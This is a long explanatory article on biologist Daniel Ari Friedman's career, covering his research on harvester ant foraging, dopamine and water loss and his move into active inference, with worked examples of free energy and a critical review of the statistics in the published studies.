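# Daniel Ari Friedman: from harvester ant research to the Active Inference Institute

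## Who Friedman is, and the two ideas behind the career

Daniel Ari Friedman is a California-based biologist who studied how ant colonies organise their search for food and who now works mainly on active inference, a mathematical framework for modelling how living things perceive and act. In *About*, a short biography current as of 2026, Friedman lists a doctorate in biology at Stanford University (2014 to 2019), research on ants and bees at the University of California, Davis (2020 to 2023), and the presidency of the Active Inference Institute, an educational non-profit that Friedman co-founded.

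Harvester ant research and active inference both bear on how a system of many parts can behave sensibly when no part has information about the whole. Harvester ant researchers look for the answer in things they can count, mostly brief contacts between ants in a small underground chamber. Active inference uses probability theory to describe belief and action in general, and Friedman and four co-authors applied it to a simulated ant colony in 2021.

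### Fruit flies and honey bees at Davis

Friedman's own CV and research pages are the main record of the early years. *Resume* (Friedman, 2024) lists a BSc in genetics with highest honours from UC Davis, 2010 to 2014, and four years as an undergraduate assistant in the laboratory of the evolutionary biologist Artyom Kopp. The work there was on the sex comb, a row of thick, dark bristles on the front legs of males in some species of *Drosophila* fruit fly. Kopp's group wanted to know how such a trait evolves through changes in enhancers, stretches of DNA that do not code for protein but control where and when a gene is active.

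In 2014 Friedman presented a poster on the enhancers of one gene, *Sex combs reduced*. His five coauthors later published a direct test without him, *A Distalless-responsive enhancer of the Hox gene Sex combs reduced* (Eksi, Barmina et al., 2018). They deleted about 3,800 base pairs of DNA roughly 33,000 base pairs from the gene. Most males with the deletion on both chromosomes grew no sex comb, and their front legs developed the bristle pattern of the middle legs.

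Friedman also worked on honey bees with Brian Johnson. Worker bees move through a sequence of tasks as they age, and Friedman recalls dissecting bee brains to find out whether gene expression (how active each gene is) played a part in those changes. The work led to a 2015 paper on honey bee genes that Friedman co-wrote with five others. Friedman credits the bees, more than the flies, as an introduction to the genetics of behaviour in eusocial insects, those whose colonies consist mostly of workers that do not reproduce, such as ants and honey bees. A year into the doctorate, Friedman was already describing research on ants by "genomic, computational, and philosophical approaches" in *Daniel Ari Friedman*, a profile for a Santa Fe Institute summer school.

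### Regulation without a leader

Friedman did a doctorate with Deborah Gordon, a Stanford ecologist whose long-term study near Rodeo, New Mexico, follows about 300 colonies of the red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, a seed-eating desert species. A mature colony has one queen and around 10,000 workers, and lives for 20 to 30 years. No ant, not even the queen, gives orders, yet the number of ants foraging rises and falls from minute to minute with the supply of seeds, which no single ant has surveyed.

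Many ant species solve a related problem by stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on the way home, and others follow it. Harvester ants don't recruit one another to food this way. Wind and floods scatter the seeds thinly, and one ant can carry a seed alone, so a trail to a single seed would be of little use. The colony has to adjust how many ants go out, which it can do without information about where the food is.

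The adjustment depends on the foragers' persistence. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed, then carries it straight home, so when food is plentiful, trips are short and ants return quickly. They come in through a tunnel one to two centimetres wide and reach a chamber where other foragers are waiting, which Gordon (2025) calls the entrance chamber in *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity*. It averages about seven centimetres by four. When the ants touch antennae, a waiting ant detects the other's cuticular hydrocarbons, a greasy coating whose chemistry differs with the task an ant performs. A waiting ant tends to leave the nest if it meets many food-bearing foragers in quick succession, and to go back down into the nest if it meets few.

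The shape of the nest helps. In all 19 nest entrances that Gordon excavated, the chambers next to the entrance chamber had no tunnels to one another. So ants travelling between the deeper nest and the outside have to pass through the entrance chamber, where the meetings happen.

Several experiments support the account, some more strongly than others. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013), in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, introduced ant mimics coated with food odour, forager odour, or both. Only the combination increased foraging, so a waiting ant responds to something more specific than crowding. Pless, Queirolo and colleagues (2015), in *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants*, replaced the roof of the chamber with glass and filmed three colonies. Ants that went on to forage had averaged 1.47 contacts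 per second, compared with 0.83 for ants that went back down. This correlation alone does not show whether contacts send ants out or whether ants on their way out bump into more nestmates.

Nautilus' *Ants Swarm Like Brains Think* (2014) describes Gordon in the field, picking up returning foragers by hand and dropping them in a bucket while cameras recorded activity at the nest entrance falling. According to the magazine, waiting ants speed up within about three seconds of a surge in returns, but retreat deeper underground only after four or five minutes without returns.

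Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned 62 such removal trials into a model with very few parts. Time runs in equal slots. Write A for the number of foragers that return with food in a slot, D for the number that leave, and α for the rate at which ants leave. Then

α(now) = max[ α(before) − q·D(before) + c·A(now) − d, α_min ]

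and D is a random number, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. Each returning forager raises the rate by c. Each departure lowers it by q, because the next ant needs time to move up the crowded tunnel. The term d lets the rate decay when little is happening, and α_min is a trickle of ants that leave regardless. Away from that floor, and with d at zero as in the published simulations, the rate holds steady only when q·D equals c·A on average. Departures then match returns if c equals q, and a colony with a larger c sends out more ants for each one that comes home.

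Prabhakar and colleagues fixed the other parameters and fitted c separately for each trial. The simulated departures followed the real ones reasonably well, including the dip after a removal. But the simulated departures tracked the returning ants more closely than the real ones did, so the ants behave more randomly than the equation predicts, or respond to things it leaves out, such as dry air.

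### Spending water to get water

A forager in the desert sun loses water by evaporation. The colony gets both food and water from the seeds it eats, producing the water by metabolising their fats. Colonies must therefore spend water to obtain water, as Friedman, Greene and Gordon (2019) put it in *The physiology of forager hydration*. On a dry day, foragers lose more water for each seed they bring in, but staying in the nest to save water means forgoing seeds.

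Temperature and humidity in the entrance chamber barely change through the day, so an ant can learn how dry it is only by going outside. The experience of one trip then affects the next. In 94 removal trials on 17 colonies over three years, Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013, *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*) found that returning foragers have a stronger effect on departures when the air is more humid. The ants' own water reserves also affect foraging. When Friedman and colleagues gave foragers a droplet of water, those ants made 1.18 times as many trips the next day as nestmates that got none.

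Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, proposed a way to join the contacts and the dryness in one mechanism. In their model the waiting ants accumulate a stimulus s according to

ds/dt = −s/τ + k·λ_in

where λ_in is the sequence of incoming foragers. Each arrival adds a fixed amount k, and the total leaks away over a time τ, so ten contacts in a few seconds count for much more than ten contacts in an hour. Enough stimulus sends an ant out. It comes back after a random delay and becomes part of the input for others, which closes the loop. How readily the stimulus triggers departures depends on a parameter that Pagliara and colleagues call volatility. Above a critical volatility the loop sustains a steady flow of foragers, and below it foraging dies out. If hot, dry trips make ants less volatile, a colony can stop work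 around midday without any ant having judged that it is time to stop. Volatility comes from equations for the firing of neurons, and Pagliara and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis to test, not as something they measured in an ant.

Colonies differ in how they balance collecting food against losing water. Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, found that about 40% cut back foraging on dry days year after year, while about 20% never did. Friedman studied such differences for his doctorate, including through experiments on dopamine. A 2025 review, *The role of dopamine in foraging decisions in social insects*, links this brain chemical to the ants' decisions about the risk of water loss.

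### Active inference

Pagliara and colleagues describe the rate of contacts as a noisy measurement of conditions outside. A waiting ant can't sense the seeds themselves, only contacts whose rate varies with how easy the seeds are to find. In active inference, every agent is in this position and must act on observations whose causes are hidden from it.

A guide from the Active Inference Institute (2024), which Friedman co-wrote with many others, explains the process to newcomers by comparing it to the game of 20 Questions. Each question is an action, each answer narrows the possibilities, and the player uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The framework is based on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that systems which persist can be described as keeping a bound on surprise low. The guide applies this principle to all systems "from elementary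 particles to planetary ecosystems". A description this general is little help in predicting what a given system will do next. Predictions about ants have to come from a particular model of ants, and it is that model's assumptions that an experiment can contradict.

The basic ingredient is a generative model, the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world (s) produce what it observes (o). The model consists of a prior p(s), the probability of each state before any evidence, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation in each state. Their product is the joint probability p(o,s).

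Surprise has a technical meaning here. It is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, so an improbable observation has high surprise whether or not anyone feels startled. To compute it exactly, an agent would have to add up p(o,s) over every possible hidden state, and outside toy problems there are far too many. Active inference therefore works with a quantity that is easier to handle. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief, a set of probabilities over the hidden states. Variational free energy is

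F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

where E_q is an average weighted by the belief q. The step from the middle expression to the right-hand one uses only the identity p(o,s) = p(s|o)·p(o). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the agent's belief with the posterior p(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. A divergence of this kind is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. So F can never fall below the surprise, and it equals the surprise exactly when the belief is right by the model's own lights.

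In a made-up example, food lies either to an ant's left or to its right, and the ant's model gives the two equal odds. The ant then smells a scent that has probability 0.8 if the food is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for left and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for right. These add up to p(o) = 0.5, so the surprise is ln 2, or 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of left is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

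Suppose the ant ignores the scent and keeps its even belief. Then

F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916

If it moves its belief in "left" to 0.8,

F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 = 0.693

The difference, 0.223, is the divergence between the old belief and the posterior. Overreacting also leaves F above its minimum, as a belief of 0.95 in "left" gives F = 0.787. In this framework, perception means adjusting q to lower F. Adjusting q cannot take F below 0.693, the surprise of the scent itself. To lower F further, the ant has to move to get different observations.

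To choose a course of action, an agent needs another score, because it has not yet made the observations that will follow. This score is expected free energy, the sum of risk and ambiguity, and lower is better. Risk is the divergence between the observations the model predicts under a course of action and those the agent prefers, with the preferences written as probabilities. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state.

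Suppose the ant, before it has smelled anything, can sniff at one of two spots, one still and one windy. At the still spot, the scent appears with the probabilities already given, 0.8 and 0.2. At the windy spot, the air is so mixed that the scent appears half the time wherever the food is. With even odds on left and right, the model predicts the scent half the time at both spots, so the risk is the same whatever the ant prefers to smell. The ambiguity is 0.500 at the still spot and 0.693 at the windy one. The still spot therefore has the lower expected free energy, so the ant sniffs there and gets information about the food.

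## Doctoral research: why harvester ant colonies differ in their foraging

For his doctoral dissertation at Stanford, Friedman studied why some harvester ant colonies cut back their foraging in dry air while their neighbours carry on. Gordon's group now calls the first kind risk-averse and the second risk-tolerant. To find the cause, Friedman examined the behaviour of whole colonies, the physiology of foragers, and gene expression in foragers' brains.

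Workers live only about a year, but the differences between colonies last longer, most likely because each new cohort inherits its caution from the queen and her mates. Daughter colonies also resemble their mothers in how dry it has to be before they forage less. Only about a quarter of colonies ever produce offspring colonies, and Gordon reported in 2013 that risk-averse colonies were more likely to do so. If caution is inherited and affects reproduction, natural selection can act on it at the level of the colony. Friedman calls the colony "the evolutionary unit" in *Feeding ants dopamine might make them smarter foragers*, a 2018 press release on the doctoral research.

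### Gene activity in two kinds of colony

In *The Role of Dopamine in the Collective Regulation of Foraging* (2018), Friedman, Pilko and colleagues began with six colonies, three that strongly reduced foraging in dry conditions and three that did not. They caught active foragers from all six on the same morning, dissected out the brains and sequenced the messenger RNA, the copies that cells make of genes in use, to measure how active each gene was from its number of copies. Each colony supplied three samples of three pooled brains, 54 brains in all.

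The two kinds of colony were very similar. Of 20,387 transcripts (distinct RNA copies), 273 (about 1.3%) differed significantly in abundance. When Friedman and his co-authors reduced each sample's full profile to its main axes of variation, the colonies did not clearly group by type.

Several of the 273 transcripts come from genes involved in biogenic amines, a family of signalling chemicals that includes dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. In the risk-averse colonies, the gene for the enzyme phenylalanine hydroxylase was 3.17 times as active, and the gene for tyramine β-hydroxylase about 1.5 times. The first enzyme makes tyrosine, the raw material for dopamine and octopamine, and the second makes octopamine. So the sequencing gave at least as much reason to suspect octopamine as dopamine. Friedman's team tested only dopamine, which earlier drug experiments had linked to foraging in ants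 and bees.

Three colonies of each kind is a small sample. A gene whose activity varies among the six colonies for reasons unrelated to humidity would still have a one in ten chance of separating the two types perfectly, because 2 of the 20 ways to pick three colonies out of six select either the three highest or the three lowest values. The search for gene functions over-represented among the 273 was also lenient, with false discovery rates of up to 0.3, at which almost a third of the listed functions could be false leads. The sequencing was a reasonable way to choose a chemical to test, but it is weak evidence about why colonies differ.

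### Feeding dopamine to the ants

Before the field trials, the researchers checked that feeding ants dopamine raises the level in their brains. They fed workers a solution of 3 or 30 milligrams of dopamine per millilitre and measured individual brains by mass spectrometry, six to nine per group. After 18 hours, the weaker solution had raised brain dopamine to 2.67 times the level in control ants, and the stronger one to about 20 times. They used the weaker solution in the field.

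The trials took place in nine colonies. The day after treatment, observers counted the foraging trips of dosed ants and of control nestmates. Ants that had swallowed dopamine made 20.5% more trips than controls in 2016 and 10.3% more in 2017, when the team repeated the trial in the same colonies. In 2017 the team also gave some foragers 3-iodotyrosine (3IY), which blocks dopamine production in insects. Those ants made 19.1% fewer trips than controls. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

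These results are evidence that dopamine affects foraging. Treated and control ants came from the same nests and foraged in the same weather, so differences between colonies cannot explain the result, and two drugs with opposite actions on dopamine changed foraging in opposite directions. The 3IY result is the less certain of the two because the researchers did not measure 3IY's effect on dopamine in harvester ant brains. Either drug could also have acted through another amine.

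How dopamine prompts an ant to forage is less clear. It might make a waiting forager respond more strongly to contact with ants bringing in food, which regulates departures, or misjudge how dry the air or its own body is. Friedman and the co-authors also consider an effect on the ant's daily clock. The counts cover groups of ants, so they cannot show whether most foragers made slightly more trips or a few made many more.

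The trials measured only how often ants went out, not whether dopamine might make them "smarter", as the press release's headline suggests. Colonies of this species that held back from foraging had more offspring, so an extra trip on a dry day may well be a mistake.

### From ants to colonies

Dopamine can make ants go out to forage without being the reason that colonies differ in their foraging. To link dopamine to those differences, Friedman's team had to compare the nine colonies with one another, and that evidence is correlational.

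They first scored each colony's sensitivity to humidity by how many fewer foraging trips it made per day for each 1% drop in humidity. Scores ranged from 27 to 266. Because the score counts trips, it can partly reflect colony size. For example, if each 1% drop in humidity reduced foraging by 1% in a colony that makes 10,000 trips a day and by 2% in one that makes 2,000, the large colony would score 100 and the small one 40, although the small one is more cautious. In later work, Gordon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each colony's foraging on dry days with its own on humid days.

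The team also measured dopamine and serotonin in forager brains from the nine colonies, using five samples per colony, each pooled from two brains. The ratio of dopamine to serotonin differed significantly among colonies. The table gives the comparisons among the traits.

| Comparison across the nine colonies | Result |
|---|---|
| Response to dopamine and sensitivity to humidity | Positive correlation, r² = 0.52, p = 0.028 |
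| Response to 3IY and sensitivity to humidity | No significant relation, p > 0.7 |
| Dopamine-to-serotonin ratio and sensitivity to humidity | No significant relation, p = 0.74 |
| Dopamine-to-serotonin ratio and response to dopamine | Negative trend, not significant, p = 0.19 |
| Response to dopamine in 2016 and in 2017 | No significant relation, p > 0.5 |

The first row is the main support for a link between dopamine and colony differences. Dopamine had the largest effect in the colonies that cut back most on foraging in dry air. If there were no real relationships, at least one of five independent comparisons would still reach p = 0.028 or lower about 13% of the time. Friedman and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.44 with p = 0.013, but a correlation of that size across nine colonies has a p-value of about 0.12. The evidence therefore rests on the ordinary correlation, which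 one or two unusual colonies can strongly affect.

The last row raises a further difficulty. Sensitivity to humidity persists from year to year. If it came from a lasting difference in how foragers respond to dopamine, colonies that responded strongly in 2016 should have tended to do so again in 2017. They showed no sign of this tendency, but nine colonies are too few to rule it out.

Even a solid correlation would have more than one explanation. Foragers in risk-tolerant colonies already go out in dry air, so a stimulant has less room to increase their foraging. Dopamine could therefore have its largest effect in risk-averse colonies even if ants' brains handled it the same way in every colony.

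### Water loss and the waxy coat

Friedman's 2019 study with Michael Greene and Gordon approached the same question through the ants' physiology. In its field experiment, where a droplet of water led foragers to make more trips, Friedman and colleagues marked 130 to 150 foragers per treatment in each of five colonies. The effect of water depended on the time of day. Early in the morning, when the air was most humid, ants given water made almost the same number of trips as the others. Over the rest of the morning, they made 1.29 times as many. The comparison ants got paint but no droplet, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the water from that of the extra handling, though handling alone would hardly matter more as the air dried.

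In the laboratory, the researchers put 74 foragers from 24 colonies into perforated vials in an oven at about 41°C, over a chemical that dries the air. Every 20 minutes, without knowing which colony each ant came from, they weighed it and checked whether it could still right itself when placed on its back. Foragers from risk-averse colonies lost water faster, lost coordination sooner and died sooner than foragers from risk-tolerant ones, although they had not started with less water in their bodies.

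The same was true of foragers from colonies that had produced offspring colonies, compared with those from colonies that had not. Friedman's team had not expected the more successful colonies to have the more vulnerable ants. They suggest that ants that dry out easily stay in the nest more on dry days, which saves their colonies water. The study did not test whether saving water leads to more offspring.

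Menzel, Fiocca and colleagues (2025), in *Cuticular hydrocarbons and collective response to water stress in a desert ant*, found a likely reason for the faster drying. An ant's greasy coating, which nestmates use to recognise its task, also keeps water in. Foragers from risk-averse colonies had a higher proportion of alkenes in this coating in both years of the study. Alkenes have a double bond that keeps the molecules from packing tightly, so a coating rich in them stays more fluid and lets more water through. The researchers analysed the coatings of 46 foragers but did not measure how fast those ants lost water.

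They also counted foragers and found that risk-averse colonies made about 11% fewer trips on dry days. For one forager, that is about 20 minutes less outside per day. Menzel's team argues that such a small difference in exposure could hardly have changed the coating, so the coating more likely affects the behaviour than the reverse.

Differences in the coating could explain why colonies forage differently, even without differences in the ants' brains. If all foragers followed the same rule, such as staying in after losing a certain amount of water, those with leakier coatings would stop sooner. In that case, giving foragers water should narrow the gap between risk-averse and risk-tolerant colonies. Friedman's field experiment could not test this because the team watched each of the five colonies on only one day, so it could not separate the effects of colony and day.

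### Eighty-five brains

Two papers from 2020 were again about the brain. In one, published in *Analytical and Bioanalytical Chemistry*, Shin, Friedman, Gordon and Venton measured neurotransmitters in single harvester ant brains from different colonies. In the 2018 comparison of colonies, Friedman had pooled brains in pairs, which partly hides how much nestmates differ.

Friedman, York and colleagues (2020), in *Gene expression variation in the brains of harvester ant foragers*, sequenced RNA from 85 individual brains, eight to ten from each of the nine colonies in the drug trials. They collected all the ants within two hours on one morning in September 2017. Gene expression was more similar among nestmates than between ants from different colonies, though nestmates also varied a good deal. This confirms that colonies differ in gene activity in the brain, but it also makes the six-colony comparison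 of 2018 harder to interpret, since any two groups of three colonies will differ in many genes.

The team then drew up three lists of genes that handle biogenic amines, one each for receptors, enzymes and transporters, before checking how any of them related to colony traits. The 13 genes for receptors, the proteins through which a cell detects these chemicals, tended to be more active in colonies more sensitive to humidity (p = 0.0006). The enzyme and transporter lists showed no such tendency, but the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that limits how fast an animal can make dopamine, was somewhat more active in the sensitive colonies (r² = 0.18). None of the lists was related to the ratio of dopamine to serotonin.

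The receptor result fits the idea that risk-averse foragers are more responsive to dopamine or a related chemical, and would explain why the amount of dopamine in the brain did not predict sensitivity. The evidence is probably weaker than the statistics suggest. The test treats the 13 genes as independent, but the activity of related genes often rises and falls together. The team also had only nine values for sensitivity to humidity, one for each colony, no matter how many brains they sequenced.

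Gene activity can also result from behaviour or thirst. A forager that lost more water on earlier trips might have different genes active in its brain for that reason alone, and foragers from risk-averse colonies do lose water faster. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to change a gene's activity and watch what the ants do, which is difficult in species that do not breed in the laboratory.

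Friedman's team also compared the protein-coding sequences of these genes with those of the honey bee and five other ant species to trace their evolution. The genes most closely associated with sensitivity to humidity had changed less than others. The team suggests that colony behaviour can evolve through changes in when and where genes are active, while the proteins stay much the same. At Davis, Friedman had studied the same kind of change in fruit fly enhancers. However, the comparison spans tens of millions of years, so it is weak evidence about selection among colonies today, and the team had no data on the reproductive success of the nine colonies.

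### Dopamine research since the doctorate

In the 2025 review *The role of dopamine in foraging decisions in social insects*, Gordon, Dajia Ye and Frances Kamhi propose that dopamine can override a forager's aversion to the risk of water loss. Their evidence from harvester ants comes from Friedman's 2018 drug trials and 2020 gene expression study.

The review describes genes for dopamine metabolism as less active in risk-averse colonies and cites the 2020 study for this. But in that study the enzyme genes showed no overall trend, and the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase was more active in the sensitive colonies. The two enzyme genes singled out in 2018 were also more active in risk-averse colonies. The direction matters because the simplest explanation of the drug trials is that risk-averse foragers are short of dopamine and the droplet supplies it. Higher enzyme activity doesn't refute this,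 since cells may increase production to compensate for a shortage, but it doesn't support it either.

Ye, Kamhi and Gordon list as current research whether risk-averse colonies have less dopamine, and how humidity affects dopamine levels. Whole-brain measurements may be too coarse to settle this. A fruit fly has 130 to 140 dopamine-producing neurons in 13 clusters on each side of the brain, and different clusters take part in learning about rewards, tracking odours and avoiding heat or cold. In honey bees, brain dopamine drops within seconds when a forager gets food. A difference confined to one cluster, or to the moment when an ant decides whether to leave, could disappear in a whole-brain average. No one has yet mapped the dopamine neurons or receptors of harvester ants. As of 2026, the Gordon Lab's *People* page lists Ye as a postdoctoral researcher working on dopamine and foraging under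 the stress of drying out, and Antoine Melet as another who studies how physiology affects the ants' behavioural flexibility.

The advantage of caution may be changing. Average annual rainfall near the study site fell from 268 millimetres in 1990–2010 to 237 in 2011–2023, and less rain means fewer seeds. A colony that stays in on dry days now gives up food when food is scarcer. Glinka, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Shifts in Demography in Changing Ecological Conditions*, used DNA from 407 colonies to sort them into 11 groups by maternal descent, and found similar survival and reproduction in all of them. They conclude that the harsher conditions are changing the population faster than natural selection is. They did not compare risk-averse with risk-tolerant colonies, so it is still unknown whether staying in on dry days benefits colonies during the drought.

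## From ant colonies to the free energy principle

Friedman became interested in the free energy principle while the ant experiments were still under way. Friedman recalled a growing interest in "formal and statistical models of perception and action" during graduate school in *Active Inference = Real OODA*, an episode of the podcast No Way Out from the postdoctoral years. This interest first appeared in print in 2018, the year of the dopamine paper, when Friedman and Martin Fortier, a researcher at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, interviewed Karl Friston.

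### Questions for Friston

The interview appeared in *ALIUS Bulletin* (2018), an annual collection of long conversations about consciousness that Fortier edited with Matthieu Koroma and Raphaël Millière. The interview's title, *Of woodlice and men*, comes from a childhood memory. When Friston was eight, he watched woodlice scurrying about a hot garden, apparently in search of shade. After half an hour he realised that they were just moving faster in the sun and slower in the shade. Because they slowed down in the shade, they stayed there longer, and so collected there without looking for it. Gordon's students explain foraging in much the same way, by local rules whose combined effect looks purposeful.

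Friston had argued that a self needs "temporal thickness", the ability to minimise surprise far into the future. Near the end, Fortier and Friedman asked whether an ant colony that stores food for later would qualify. Friston answered that it would depend on whether the colony had a model of the outcomes of actions it did not take, and that researchers would have to find physical evidence of such a model. To be self-aware, the colony would also have to distinguish its own acts from those of others. Only a creature that lives among others like itself needs to make this distinction, so Friston doubted that a colony was self-aware unless it spent much of its time dealing with other colonies.

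### The ant colony as a test of theories

Friedman took the question further with Eirik Søvik of Volda University College in Norway. In *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* (2019), they used the colony to examine the theories, without trying to settle whether colonies have subjective experience.

Friedman and Søvik compare a theory of consciousness to a weighing scale. People normally trust a scale and use it to weigh unknown objects, which Friedman and Søvik call a forward test. If the readings stop making sense, people check the scale with known weights, which is a reverse test. Nobody has calibrated a theory of consciousness. The Ant Colony Test checks whether each theory predicts, or at least allows, a conscious colony.

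Theories that tie consciousness to particular brain structures rule colonies out from the start, so the test adds little to them. It is more useful for theories about patterns of activity. Some neuroscientists associate awareness with synchronised rhythms in neural firing. Ant colonies also have collective rhythms, lasting from seconds to seasons, which arise from interactions among workers. Friedman and Søvik argue that anyone who dismisses the colony's rhythms has to explain why similar ones count as evidence of awareness in a brain.

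Andrew Barron and Colin Klein had proposed that insects have experiences because an insect's brain builds an integrated model of the space around its body. Colonies also use the space around them efficiently, and some evidence suggests that spatial illusions fool them. Barron and Klein require the information to be integrated in one central place, which a colony seems to lack. Friedman and Søvik ask what a centre contributes, since they can think of no behaviour that depends on it.

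Friedman and Søvik propose testing a whole colony for emotion by adapting an experiment used on individual animals. Researchers teach an animal that one cue means a reward and another means something unpleasant, then upset the animal and show it a cue halfway between the two. If it hangs back more than usual, the researchers infer a negative emotional state, and honey bees have shown this effect. In the colony version, foraging would be the response and shaking or a drug would be the treatment. If the colony hung back, Friedman and Søvik argue, it would be inconsistent to attribute an emotional state to the bees but not to the colony.

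One way out of that dilemma is that each shaken ant might be anxious by itself, and the colony's reluctance would then be the sum of their moods. Friedman and Søvik answer that a drug that alters human consciousness also acts directly on only some of a person's cells. But an ant, unlike a neuron, can perhaps take the test alone. The experiment would be more informative if the colony showed the bias and its workers, tested singly, did not.

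Friedman and Søvik also consider integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by Φ, a number for how much a system integrates information as a whole. Under the theory, consciousness exists at the level where Φ is highest. They expect Φ to be higher for a working colony than for the same workers kept apart, and infer that the colony would count as conscious under the theory. This is the wrong comparison, because the colony's Φ would have to exceed that of each worker's brain, where the connections are far denser than those among ants. Friedman and Søvik acknowledge that nobody had calculated Φ for a real biological system.

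They discuss the free energy principle by returning to Friston's answer from the interview. Neighbouring colonies compete directly and adjust their behaviour to one another over days and years, so the condition that Friston doubted may often hold. They suggest that contacts among workers might mimic those in a hungrier colony and so stimulate foraging, which could be a case of a colony "imagining" an alternative. They conclude that the principle might support a rudimentary self-awareness in colonies, but note that few experiments bear on it.

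The analogy with calibrating a scale is imperfect because calibration requires an object of known weight, and nobody knows whether an ant colony is conscious. The test therefore can't show that a theory gives a wrong answer, though it can usefully show that the theory's supporters apply their criterion to brains but not to colonies.

### Back at Davis

After the doctorate, Friedman returned to Davis to work with Brian Johnson and Tim Linksvayer, who both co-wrote the 2015 honey bee paper. Friedman dates the post from 2019 in the résumé, while other biographies give 2020. A US National Science Foundation fellowship ran from October 2020 to 2023, which may explain the difference.

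In 2020, the three published a review, *Distributed physiology and the molecular basis of social life in eusocial insects*. In most animals, hormones and nerves coordinate the organs of a single body, but in a colony, pheromones and other signals also carry some of this regulation between bodies. A worker's gene activity can therefore depend on its nestmates as well as on its own condition, which complicates any study that compares the brains of individual foragers, including Friedman's.

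The honey bee work, which Friedman, Johnson, Linksvayer and three others released in 2023, was a meta-analysis that combined gene expression data from many studies to compare gene activity across the bees' tissues. They released it with a software pipeline for processing such data. So Friedman continued to work on genomics alongside active inference for several years. The 2021 ant model paper lists two affiliations at Davis, the entomology department and the Active Inference Lab, the volunteer group that later became the Institute.

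In *From Ants to Active Inference with Daniel Ari Friedman*, a 2024 podcast conversation with Andrea Hiott, Friedman gave a practical reason for changing tools. Biologists and computer scientists had been simulating ant colonies for decades, but each group seemed to start over with a new design, and few models built on earlier ones. This was his impression, which he had not checked. A common framework would let a researcher model one ant, add more ants years later, and then add a tree for them to climb. He compared active inference, which is not by itself an account of any particular system, to a tool on a workshop wall.

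### Simulated ants in a maze

*Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021), which Friston co-authored, put this idea into practice. It adapted a program that another co-author, Axel Constant, had developed with others to simulate a single agent looking over patterned objects. The new simulation has many agents, which smell instead of see and can leave scent behind. The team describes the result as the first active inference model of stigmergy and the first to focus on insect behaviour.

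The ants live on a grid of 40 by 40 cells and can walk only within a T-shaped maze. The nest is at the foot of the T and the food is in one of the two arms. A run lasts 2,000 time steps, and the food switches arms every 500 steps, so the colony has to find it again three times. Biologists use mazes of this shape to study how real ants choose between paths.

An ant senses only the scent in its own cell and the eight cells around it, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its generative model covers only those nine positions. After every step, the program copies the scent levels around the ant's new position into the model. The ant has no map or memory, and it doesn't learn.

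At each step the ant can stay where it is or move to one of the eight neighbouring cells. It scores the nine options by expected free energy, looking one step ahead, and then picks one at random, weighted towards those with better scores. Its preferences are a set of probabilities, C, which rise with the level of scent.

The scoring turns out to be simple. The ant reads the scent without error, so ambiguity is zero. Each move leads to one definite scent level o, so the risk is −ln C(o), and this is the whole of the expected free energy G. The program converts scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes the chance of each move proportional to e^(−G). If nothing else scales the scores, then

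P(move to a cell) = C(scent in that cell) / (sum of C over the nine cells)

Suppose the ant's preferences assign 0.16 to the scent level in one neighbouring cell and 0.02 to the level in each of the other eight cells. The ant moves to the scented cell with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 8 × 0.02), or one half. If it had no preference among scent levels, it would choose each cell with probability one in nine and wander at random.

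In the model, outbound ants leave no scent. An ant that reaches the food turns back and marks its path, still drawn to scent but now also pulled towards the nest. The modellers took this pattern from red wood ants. Argentine ants can also mark the ground on the way out. The modelled ants affect one another only through these marks, and each ant that follows a trail to food strengthens it on the way home.

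The simulated ants prefer scent but have no preference for food, which only triggers their journey home. This reverses the usual account of foraging, in which food is the reward and the trail is a cue that leads to it. The colony still gets fed because the strongest scent tends to lie where ants have recently found food.

Friedman and his co-authors simulated colonies of 10, 30, 50 and 70 ants. Colonies of all four sizes found the food and built trails to it. In example runs, the scent built up in one arm and then, after the food moved, gradually in the other. This did not happen when the ants had no preference among scent levels, so following scent matters to the result.

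The team also measured two properties of the colony, one of which was the number of round trips between nest and food. The number of trips per ant varied with colony size, but not proportionally. The published curves show one representative run for each colony size, and the team did not explore how maze size or the amount of scent affects the result, so they drew no general conclusion.

The other measure was meant to be the average distance between ants. It settled at around 100 for the colony of 10 and around 900 for the colony of 70. These can't be average distances, because no two cells in the grid are more than about 55 cells apart. They look like the sum of the distances between all pairs of ants, divided by the number of ants once instead of twice, which makes the figure grow with the colony. Dividing again gives about 10 cells for the small colony and 13 for the large one, so most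 of the apparent difference comes from the formula.

The colony probably switches arms more because some ants happen to stray from the old trail than because that trail decays. The team attributes the switch partly to decay, but the scent fades by only 0.01% per step, or about 5% over the 500 steps before the food moves again.

Friedman and colleagues called the model a proof of principle and did not test it against field or laboratory data. They said they were using active inference as a statistical instrument, without claiming that ants really compute this way.

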